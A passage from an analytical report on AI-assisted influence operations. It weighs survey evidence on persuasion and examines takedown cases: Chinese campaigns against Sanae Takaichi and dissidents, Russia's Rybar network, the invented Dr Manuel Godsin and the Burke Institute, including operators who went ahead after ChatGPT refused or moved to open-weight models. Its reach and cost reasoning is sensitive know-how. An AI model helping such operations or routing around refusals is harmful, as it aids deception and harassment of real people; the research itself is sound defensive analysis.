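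Paraphrasing had a clearer advantage against software. Several publicly available AI-text detectors did little better than guessing when distinguishing the paraphrases from the original tweets, and filters for duplicate text would probably miss them too. Platforms can still look for fake accounts by their behavior, regardless of wording. On this evidence, AI paraphrasing helps an operation keep its posts online more than it helps get them believed.

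### Whether repeated exposure adds up

Real campaigns also spread their messages over weeks or months. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the effects of such messages add up, using articles in the style of Fox News and MSNBC. They found no reliable sign that reading articles in two successive weeks was more persuasive than reading one, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. The effect of two Fox-style articles could have been nearly six times that of one, or nearly five times as large in the opposite direction. They calculated that a proper test with these articles would need between 11,000 and 33,000 participants, depending on the design, even if the second article worked as well as the first.

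This gap is serious because the case for high-volume propaganda depends heavily on repetition. More exposure may also push people in different directions. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who already distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action, while those who trusted it became more likely to support action. If propaganda works similarly, posting more of it might strengthen opposition as well as support.

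### What the surveys leave out

Survey experiments are good at comparing two texts because everyone reads them under the same conditions. The finding that GPT-3 persuaded readers nearly as well as real propagandists is therefore fairly solid. The 23-point rise in agreement is a much less reliable guide to how much propaganda persuades people outside a survey.

The biggest difference between these experiments and ordinary exposure is that researchers pay people to read. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters for chatbots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One assigned conversation about a universal basic income moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks with a chatbot that raised the subject only when it came up naturally moved them by 0.034, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject.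 A propaganda post would probably lose at least as much of its effect outside an experiment, since people can scroll past it.

Surveys also usually measure opinions within minutes of exposure. Baum and colleagues found that the effect of one Fox article on marijuana laws lasted more than a week, while the effect of Fox articles on breaking up technology companies almost disappeared in about a week. They note that recent research has mostly failed to find the sleeper effect, which weakens one of Paul and Matthews's explanations for the success of Russian propaganda.

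Participants rarely see anyone dispute the messages, whereas Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 competed with far more posts from politicians and news media. Participants also don't usually see the account or website that a message came from. An account with no followers would give some readers a reason to doubt the message, while a convincing copy of a newspaper's website could make it more believable.

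Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in studies, the results should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a fair challenge, but outsiders would find it very hard to notice a change of one or two percentage points in public opinion or to trace it to its cause.

### When small effects matter

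Michael Tomz, one of Goldstein's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that small effects can matter because elections are often decided at the margins. Whether they matter in practice depends on how many people a campaign reaches.

In an election with 5 million voters, a candidate who leads by half a percentage point is ahead by 25,000 votes. Just over 12,500 people switching from the leader to the rival would reverse the result, because each switch changes the gap by two votes. A campaign that reaches 50,000 of the leader's voters has to convert a quarter of them, which is more than the original propaganda achieved in the survey on much easier subjects, but one that reaches 1 million has to convert only one in 80. A small effect can therefore decide a close election if the campaign reaches a large share of the voters it needs to persuade. The Internet Research Agency's tweets were too concentrated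 in a few people's feeds to reach anything close to that share.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* similarly argues that, for content in general, the most widely seen items often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. In Goldstein's survey, GPT-3's unedited articles had 83 per cent of the effect of the originals, so they would need only about 20 per cent more readers to have the same total effect.

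Those extra readers can still cost more than AI saves. The Social Design Agency paid about $275 for every 100 clicks on its Facebook advertisements, and writing the advertisements by hand would have added perhaps $28. If each click led to one person reading an article as persuasive as those in the survey, the agency would have paid about $13.20 with human writers for each person who came to agree with a claim. With free but unedited GPT-3 text, it would have paid $14.40, so AI would have weakened the campaign. With the improved instructions, it would have paid $12.50, about 5 per cent less than with human writers. These dollar amounts are far too low, because they assume that people who click are as attentive as paid participants. The comparison still holds if both kinds of text lose the same share of their effect outside the survey.

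AI offers more to an operation that previously had nobody who could write for its audience, since any readers it gains are new. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will make little difference to public opinion in general, but will most help groups that previously had limited means of producing content.

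## China's online influence operations and their use of AI

The Chinese government was already having people write propaganda posts in bulk for Chinese social media years before ChatGPT existed. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger leaked two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district of fewer than half a million people in Jiangxi province. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identifies 43,757 posts in the emails that were written at the government's direction but presented as the opinions of ordinary people.

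Chinese internet users call the writers of such posts the "50-cent party", after a rumour that each post earns its author half a yuan, or about eight American cents. King and colleagues found no evidence of such payments. Employees of more than 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, wrote nearly all the posts, probably as part of their jobs. In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, the researchers found none that argued with the government's critics, although journalists and most scholars had believed that these writers did so. They estimate that about 80 per cent of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

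The posts came in bursts, often when officials feared that people might gather to protest. On the day of the 2013 Shanshan riots in Xinjiang, in China's far west, the district circulated an alert at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to change the subject, which is the crowding-out strategy described earlier, but they could not measure how well it distracted people.

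Their estimate of 448 million posts a year nationwide, which Musser used in his cost model, is extrapolated from this one district and has no margin of error. About 212 million of those posts went to commercial sites, where they made up about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts published each year. The paper's figure of one in 178 counts all 448 million, though more than half of them appeared on government sites. Because their average share was so small, the posts could crowd out a story only in concentrated bursts. The government could also censor competing posts, an advantage it doesn't have on foreign platforms.

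### Spamouflage

King and colleagues raised the possibility that China's police also fabricated posts, perhaps under different rules. In August 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, linked people associated with Chinese law enforcement to Spamouflage, the large foreign campaign whose video Venezuela's foreign minister had once retweeted. Investigators had been removing pieces of the campaign since 2019. Rosen (2023) wrote in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that Meta had tied these pieces together for the first time, and called Spamouflage the largest known cross-platform covert operation in the world.

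Meta's *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes an influence operation whose operators worked in shifts in different parts of China, with breaks for lunch and supper. They apparently received their internet access and instructions from a central source. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comment, occasionally with a serial number still attached. Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages, and found the operation on more than 50 platforms and forums, including TripAdvisor and a Nigerian forum.

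Around 560,000 accounts followed Spamouflage's Facebook pages, but most were probably fakes from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil that came with pages the operators had bought from spammers. One page switched from advertising lingerie in Chinese to discussing riots in Kazakhstan in English. The operators also wrote poorly. They called George Floyd "Freud", and in a cartoon attacking the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, they called it the "Protection guard". Many of the comments on Spamouflage posts came from other Spamouflage accounts. Meta described the results as "high volume, low reach" and suggested that the operators might simply have been filling a production quota.

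A language model could have corrected the translations and worded each comment differently, but not supplied real followers. If bad writing kept readers away, China's later campaigns should have attracted more of them once good writing became easy to produce.

### The "cyber special operations" reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one such effort in unusual detail. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly wanted help polishing status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

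According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user said that together the teams ran thousands of accounts across Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms, and had published millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones. The teams used AI, mainly open-weight models running on their own computers, to monitor and profile people, translate, and create content. The user said the models the province had tried included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese.

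OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used, and its figures for their staff and accounts come from the user. If the description is right, the teams had largely made the choice Musser's model predicts for a careful operator. They were still exposed, because one person used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised China's human-rights record in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister later that month. The proposed six-part plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs.

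ChatGPT refused, but at the end of October the user returned with a status report on a campaign that covered five of the six subjects, all except Inner Mongolia. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, so the refusal delayed them by two weeks at most.

OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the status report meaning "right-wing symbiont" and found small numbers of posts using it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, beginning in late October. Many of the accounts were new, and their memes covered the subjects in the plan. This is good evidence that the campaign was real, because strangers are unlikely to have invented the same odd phrase at the same time. OpenAI's models do not seem to have produced the material, though one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

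Hardly anyone saw the operation's posts. By 28 November, none of the three versions of a video that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the posts on X typically had no likes, shares or replies. According to the user's own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI could examine only what was left, so it may have missed posts that did better, though accounts removed that quickly had little time to attract followers.

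The operators also made language mistakes despite having AI. One meme had a Chinese headline above a Japanese caption. The hashtag was awkward Japanese, and in November the operators seem to have switched to a more natural version. The change made no visible difference, since the YouTube channel posted the video under both versions and neither attracted an audience.

### What 50,000 posts achieved

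The Takaichi campaign might have been an unusually bad one, but the user also supplied a broader count. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them had received more than 300 shares or comments. The success rate by that measure was therefore below

150 / 50,000 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

The unit published more than 333 posts for each one that passed the mark. Propaganda agencies tend to exaggerate their achievements, so such an unflattering figure is easier to believe. The real success rate could be even lower, because some of the shares and comments may have come from the unit's own accounts, as they did with Spamouflage. However, 300 is a fairly high threshold, and a post that drew 50 comments from real people would count as a failure. The figure also doesn't measure how many people read a post without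 responding.

On the lottery view, ten times as many posts might produce 1,500 successes, but only if the success rate stayed the same. That seems doubtful for an operation that could lose almost 200 accounts in a few days.

If the user's figure of 300 operators is even roughly right, the unit probably had enough writers to produce the 50,000 posts without AI. A former Russian troll described a quota of 135 comments a shift. At that rate, the posts would take about 370 shifts, or less than two per operator.

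### Two campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write their posts. OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China.

It named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". The users were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Posing as Americans, they claimed that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power companies compete for payments to have electricity available when demand is highest. Fake accounts on X then posted the material alongside links to genuine news stories. The team also asked for code to automate logging in to several platforms and for help editing a report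 on how to build durable, believable Facebook accounts, which suggests it knew that distribution was the difficult part.

The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The users asked for material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan, and for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. The X accounts that posted the material interacted with others that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their personal data, but those others did not appear to use text from OpenAI's models.

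Neither campaign gained much of an audience. OpenAI placed the tariffs activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. It also found no meaningful spread of the data-centre material beyond the operation's own activity. Although these operators had one of the best writing tools available, their results look much like those of Spamouflage in 2023.

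OpenAI has a stake in the debate it describes because it needs data centres, and the false claims about leaked data attacked its own product. Its summary also advocates for AI infrastructure, calling it "a foundation of US technological leadership". This makes its finding of low reach more credible, since a company that wanted to blame China for opposition to data centres would have been tempted to report a larger effect. Its presentation of the case deserves more caution. OpenAI acknowledges that the public was already concerned about energy prices and that the debate is legitimate, but a reader who sees only the headline could conclude that complaints about electricity bills are Chinese propaganda. If that happened, publicity about the campaign would have affected the debate more than the campaign did.

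### Taiwan's official figures

Taiwan is a more favourable target for Beijing, because the two sides share a language and Taiwanese politics centres on relations with China. Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, regularly publishes counts of what it calls controversial, disputed or false information from China. The Taipei Times (2025) reported the totals for 2023 and 2024, and the Taipei Times (2026) those for 2025. *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for the first nine months of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Taiwan Says China-Linked False or Disputed Information Rose About 48%* (2026) gives the comparison with 2025.

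| Period | Items attributed to China | Suspicious or fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.329 million | |
| 2024 | 2.159 million | 28,216 |
| 2025 | 2.314 million | 45,590 |
| January to September 2025 | More than 1.69 million | |
| January to September 2026 | More than 2.5 million | |

The bureau says that China uses AI to produce realistic disinformation, but its annual totals cover all disputed material and do not separate AI-made posts from the rest. People sometimes mistake the totals for counts of AI-made posts. In April 2025, according to the Taipei Times, the bureau counted 510,000 controversial items for the year so far and warned separately about AI. Wang, in *Generative Propaganda Explained*, described these items as more than 500,000 "AI-generated or manipulated posts".

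In April 2026, the bureau reported about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, which it described as products of generative AI, according to the Taipei Times. This is the closest thing to an official count of AI-made posts, but it is unclear what period it covers or how the bureau established that AI had written the messages. The method matters because publicly available detectors did little better than guessing on the AI paraphrases that Dash and colleagues tested.

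The trend does not follow the progress of AI very closely. The total rose by 62 per cent in 2024 but by only 7 per cent in 2025, even though language models improved a great deal that year. It then rose by about 48 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Taiwan elected a president in January 2024 and prepared for local elections in November 2026, so China may post more when there is a vote to influence. The bureau may also have become better at finding the material.

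No outside researcher appears to have checked these totals, and the bureau has an interest in showing that the threat is large. The closest thing to an independent check is Meta's removal of accounts that officials had flagged on Threads, its text-based platform. Officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts in the weeks before the local elections as suspected parts of a Chinese campaign, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe* reports that Meta took thousands of them down. The removals suggest that the officials were right to find the accounts suspicious, but they don't confirm who ran them or provide evidence about the other 2.5 million items.

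Evidence on reach is also limited. In 2025 the bureau passed about 3,200 items, roughly one in 720, to government agencies for a response. Perhaps the rest did not seem worth answering. Some of the more worrying episodes involved few accounts. During Chinese military exercises in April 2025, according to the bureau, hackers took over more than a dozen accounts on PTT, a popular Taiwanese bulletin board. Unlike new fake accounts, stolen accounts already have a history and an identity that other users may recognise.

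Wang helped researchers interview journalists and fact-checkers in Taiwan around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers had expected a flood of deepfake videos, but mostly heard about people using AI to amplify existing opinions. AI could reword a message endlessly, and could write in Taiwanese idiom instead of the mainland phrases that used to give Chinese operators away. *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, also reports that Chinese bots increasingly amplify stories already in circulation. One example is a rumour, dating from 2021, that the United States will abandon Taiwan once it has taken over the island's semiconductor industry. However, FPRI puts more weight on AI-made video, which it says replaced much of the text before the 2024 election.

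Local idiom helps an account pass as Taiwanese, an advantage Spamouflage lacked, but neither source measures whether it attracts more readers or changes their views. Experts cited in *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) warn that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even when it does not directly influence how people vote. If Beijing aims to erode that trust, surveys of trust would measure its success better than counts of posts.

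### When the audience is one person

A campaign can succeed with little engagement. Someone who sends a dissident 100 abusive replies needs only the dissident to read them, and the number of replies can itself do harm, even if nobody else likes, shares or believes them. False complaints about an account are aimed at the platform's moderators, and lookalike accounts are aimed at people searching for the real one. The formula used so far, which multiplies the number of messages by the number of readers and the share who are persuaded, doesn't describe such campaigns.

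Much of the work described in the "cyber special operations" reports was of this kind. The user referred to more than 100 tactics for pressuring and silencing critics, and OpenAI could compare some of them with public evidence.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an invented obituary and pictures of a gravestone | Voice of America's Chinese service had described such a campaign in 2023, and an X account calling itself his funeral committee posted an obituary that August |
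| A website published the personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 had the name the user gave as its logo |
| Thousands of false complaints led X to restrict the account of the critic Hui Bo, and dozens of fake accounts copied it | X had restricted the account, and several copies appeared in searches, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints |
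| Operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States | No public evidence to compare |
| Operators forged papers from an American county court to get a platform to remove content | No public evidence to compare; the user quoted an official as saying that the attempt was not completed |

The matches show that somebody carried out several of these campaigns. They are weaker evidence that the user's colleagues were responsible, because a police employee could have taken credit for other people's work or for events reported in the press.

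Evidence of harm is harder to find. According to the user's reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely, and platforms closed some of their accounts. These are again an agency's claims about its own success. OpenAI thinks they "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological harassment the user described. It also found that three of the named targets, including Li Ying (known online as Teacher Li), still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

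That is only mildly reassuring, because famous dissidents are the people least likely to be driven offline, and someone can keep posting while living in fear or avoiding certain subjects. Outsiders would also have difficulty identifying anyone who did give up. Interviews with a broad group of targets, including people who had stopped posting, would be much better evidence than checking which accounts are still open.

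These campaigns are more frightening than ordinary abuse because the people behind them have police powers and colleagues who can visit a target's family. In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass and threaten dissidents living in the United States. The ChatGPT user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China over a suspected pro-Taiwan tweet. In another case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of them online as if members of the public had put them up.

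AI supplies none of that power, and the campaign about Jie Lijian's death dates from 2023, so harassment on this scale was possible before the latest models. AI can still reduce the labour involved. The user suggested that operators had sent some false complaints with AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. The data-centre team asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying. OpenAI reports that its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks, but an open-weight model on the team's own computers might have complied. Making abuse easier to produce would probably do little to silence someone like Li, who has withstood years of it. It could matter more to critics with a few hundred followers, whom the police may previously have thought too unimportant to justify an operator's time.

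## Russian operators who used ChatGPT, and what takedown reports can show

OpenAI has also caught Russian operators using ChatGPT, and its 2026 reports describe three of their operations in detail. One belonged to a network that already had a large following, one placed articles on African news sites, and one promoted the sham International Burke Institute. All three used ChatGPT, so the differences in their reach probably came from something else.

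### Six tweets from one prompt

Rybar is a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar. The users mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of this material appeared on Rybar's own accounts and website, and some on X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar.

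A single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

The comparison covers only six tweets, and their wording was not identical. But it is unusually clean because the same model wrote all six in response to the same request, and wording is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The smaller account would have had to post more than 2,600 such tweets to match the views of the larger account's single tweet. At Musser's average cost, a person could have written the successful tweet for about 44 cents, so ChatGPT contributed very little to its 150,000 views.

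ChatGPT may have been more useful for imitating independent voices. Four Telegram channels posted comments from another batch, and two of them quoted the other two, so they looked like separate channels responding to one another. Experiments by Harkins and Petty suggest this could make a message more persuasive, but nobody has measured whether it did here.

The main user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. These included running social media accounts, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify the material. Another prompt concerned a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

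That money would pay for about 1.4 million human-written posts at Musser's average cost per post, far more than such a project would need. Local agents, events and paid articles are the expensive items, and a language model does little to reduce their cost. The figure is only the asking price in a sales pitch, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the plans.

OpenAI rated the operation at the top end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because its posts spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet picked them up. AI clearly helped with only one of the five steps, making content. The posts reached their audience through accounts that already had followers.

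### An invented expert on African news sites

The Africa operation used a single ChatGPT account, which probably belonged to someone in Russia. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted a manager's Russian-language instructions, including edits and detailed feedback on articles. The operation was therefore still paying people to review what the model wrote.

Some of the text went to Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in countries such as Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The pages attracted few followers. One had about 3,000 when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none.

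The long articles did better. African news websites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. The photograph used for him also appeared on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline was on 53 articles, but it is unclear how many ChatGPT wrote. The *Sunday Independent*, a South African newspaper, was among the publishers.

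The articles typically praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, though some covered local matters, such as a German arms manufacturer's South African subsidiary. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise President Trump's team.

OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four, above Rybar, because news sites had published its articles. Nobody has published figures for how many people read the Godsin articles, while one of Rybar's tweets had 150,000 views. An operation rates higher on the scale if it gets into the mainstream media, however few people read it, so the ratings do not rank the two operations by audience.

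AI helped this operation make its content and may also have helped get that content seen. A Russian operator who can submit a long article in fluent English has a better chance of being published by an editor who is short of material. But OpenAI does not say how the articles reached the editors or whether anyone paid to have them published, as Soviet agencies sometimes did.

### The institute's borrowed scholars

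The International Burke Institute presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel, and its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It promoted a "sovereignty index" that supposedly measured each country's independence and presented Russia favorably. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts about the website's articles. They also generated replies to real writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, usually with a request to follow the institute.

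The articles were mostly copied, sometimes carelessly. One was a Migration Policy Institute article whose authors included Kate Hooper, but the Burke website credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry.

Brandt argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI let the operators promote the institute without the language mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. This is true of the posts at most. An article on the website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for "traffic light" that no German or English speaker would choose. On one of their Telegram channels, the operators promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". They had a tool that could have corrected both mistakes, but evidently did not use it to do so.

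The institute has rejected the accusations. According to The Jerusalem Post, it says it works in Israel and publishes original research, along with a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". That last claim is hard to reconcile with the misattributed articles. Brandt adds that UNICEF denied being a partner, and that at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were on the institute's list but had never heard of it. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

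Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes parts of the operation that OpenAI's account leaves out. On Instagram, the operators created fake analysts, journalists and former officials, using AI to generate photographs of them and videos of them speaking to the camera. They also uploaded research papers by fictitious authors to real academic websites.

The operation attracted only about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram, although the operators had spent around $6,400 on advertising, or at least $16 per follower. Its Telegram channels did better, most with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three. AI helped to make the posts and personas. The personas were presumably meant to make the institute more believable, but there is no evidence that they did.

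### What the prompts gave away

Because the operators used ChatGPT instead of hiring writers, OpenAI had a record of their work. The six X accounts in the Rybar case had no visible connection, but OpenAI could see that one prompt had produced all six tweets. Varied wording makes AI text harder for a platform to detect, but it does not hide the text's origin from the company whose model generated it.

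Requests for routine office work were just as revealing. One of the Burke operators asked for logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, then repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. These requests linked the institute to channels that mostly posted about other things. In a separate campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a user in Pakistan pasted in instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The Chinese police employee's status reports were similarly useful to investigators.

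Companies can also share their findings with each other. OpenAI began investigating the Africa operation after Meta sent it a lead, and Meta found the Burke accounts after OpenAI shared information about them.

How much exposure harms an operation depends on what it was hiding. Rybar's Telegram subscribers already know they are reading a pro-Russian channel, so the ban probably did it little harm there. The Burke Institute needed its disguise far more, but its website was still publishing new material after OpenAI's report, according to Brandt. The Africa operation has lost Godsin, an invented name it can replace with another. These losses seem greater than the two hours' wages in Musser's model but smaller than the loss of a whole campaign.

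### When operators change models

Banned operators can switch to another company's model, and some use several from the start. The Africa user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to edit a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. In such cases, each AI company sees only part of the work.

Refusals and bans have not stopped operators who had an alternative. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and the CopyCop network moved from OpenAI's models to altered versions of Llama. Neither seems to have gained a larger audience as a result. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that pool accounts from several AI companies, which would make a single ban less disruptive, but it reports only hacking groups using them, not propagandists.

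Switching also makes the companies' reports harder to interpret. A company stops receiving an operation's requests whether a ban ends the operation or drives it to an open-weight model. A fall in reported cases could therefore mean that there is less propaganda or that the companies can't see as much of it.

### What the companies agree on

The companies that publish these reports agree that propagandists now use AI routinely. Meta identified some generative AI in every influence network in its August 2026 report, and says AI was only an occasional tactic a year earlier. The companies also broadly agree that AI has not transformed results. Meta still catches these networks through account behaviour and technical clues, which AI-written text does not hide. OpenAI said in its February report that AI-generated content "does not appear to have been the decisive factor" in how well operations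 did.

Google has reported similar findings. In May 2026 it said that influence operators were using Gemini for research, writing and translation, but had not gained any "breakthrough capabilities" from it. SecurityBrief reports that Google has also seen gains in productivity, but had not observed interactive AI bots working successfully in live influence campaigns. Google's finding is limited evidence about reach, because in May the company had not found any of the content that operators made with Gemini in circulation, and so could not know how many people had read it.

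In 2025, Anthropic reported that an influence service had used Anthropic's model Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share posts. Meta also describes a commercial operation in Israel that used AI to write comments automatically so that its main accounts would look popular. Both operations tried to use AI for distribution, where the earlier cases suggest that operators most need help.

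Meta's figures allow a rough check on whether AI use by itself brings followers. Four of the networks in its report had links to Russia and a published advertising budget:

| Network | Followers, at most | Advertising | Cost per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run from France and Spain, probably for Russians, and aimed at France and several African countries | 189,600 | $21,400 | $0.11 |
| Run from Russia, aimed at countries including Moldova, Libya and Syria | 64,600 | $27,600 | $0.43 |
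| Run from Russia, aimed at Hungary before its election | 15,200 | $1,400 | $0.09 |
| International Burke Institute | 400 | $6,400 | $16 |

All four networks used AI, yet their cost per follower differed by a factor of more than 170. Some of the followers may have been fake or may have come with pages the operators bought, and not every advertisement is meant to win followers. Still, AI use cannot explain the difference, since all four used it. The network run from France and Spain built its following with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then showed those followers political posts. These figures cannot show whether AI helped all four a little, because there is no network without AI to compare them with.

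Meta also reports that the Social Design Agency and its partners, the organisations behind Doppelganger, have changed their approach. They still run a high-volume advertising campaign, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere", but have added several smaller campaigns with different targets and methods. If easier text production had made high volume more rewarding, one would expect them to rely on volume alone. Meta credits its own defences for the change and says that it typically blocks Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. The clicks that CheckFirst counted show that Meta was less successful in the past.

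The ratings OpenAI gives these operations have risen since 2024, but Rybar's existing followers, the African news sites and the Latin American operation's local staff explain the rise better than improvements in ChatGPT do.

### The operations nobody reports

All this evidence describes operations that somebody caught, usually while the operators were using a hosted model, and that a company then chose to write about. This sample could make AI propaganda look more or less successful than it is.

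Suppose 20 of 100 operations reach a large audience, a success rate of 20 per cent. If investigators catch half of the failures but only a quarter of the successes, they will see 40 failures and 5 successes, and conclude that 11 per cent of operations succeed. If they instead catch a quarter of the failures and half of the successes, they will see 20 failures and 10 successes, and conclude that 33 per cent succeed.

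Takedown reports probably understate how often these operations succeed. Operators who paste their budgets and their manager's instructions into an American company's chatbot are not the most careful, and more skilled ones may use only open-weight models and never appear in a report. Platforms also remove some operations before they can build an audience, so a low follower count may partly reflect an early ban.

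But a fake that millions of people see is also likely to reach journalists, fact-checkers and the officials it misrepresents, whereas an account with 12 followers may go unnoticed for years. Godsin, for example, became visible by getting published, and someone had reported that he did not exist before OpenAI described the case. Companies may also prefer to publish unusual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that the Burke Institute had a small audience, but wrote about it largely because of its elaborate construction.

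The companies' interests could further bias their reports. Meta wants to show that its defences work, and Google sells threat intelligence, which customers buy only if they believe in the threat. OpenAI benefits from appearing vigilant, and also from finding that its product did little harm. Brandt wants AI companies to publish such reports as regularly as social media companies have done. This would help, especially if they also stated how many operations they had found but not reported.

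Investigators are less likely to have missed a large successful operation than a small one. A campaign with millions of readers has to post its messages where investigators can find them too, although they may mistake it for a domestic movement. Operations aimed at a few people, or at a small country with few journalists, could more easily escape notice. The reports are therefore reasonable evidence that AI does not automatically bring an audience, but poor evidence of how often AI-assisted operations succeed.

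Comparisons within a single operation are more reliable because they don't depend on how typical that operation is. Rybar's six tweets all came from the same network, so how OpenAI found that network cannot explain the difference between 57 views and 150,000.

Studying readers instead of operators, as Eady and colleagues did, would avoid some of these problems. Even so, they could count only posts from accounts that Twitter had already caught.

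## Fabricated video and voices in the election campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The operators in OpenAI's reports mostly used AI to write text. Another Russian-aligned campaign, running since 2023, uses AI mainly for video, voices and pictures. Researchers call this campaign Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679. Its operators put a real news organisation's logo on a false report, post the report on several platforms, and then write to journalists to ask whether it is true.

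CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* summarises a 2025 report by CheckFirst, a Finnish company, and Reset Tech, a London non-profit. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* gives the main figures. Between July 2023 and June 2024 the two organisations found 230 distinct items, including pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites. Between September 2024 and May 2025 they found 587, and the operators had used AI to make most of them. Output rose from about 19 items a month to about 70.

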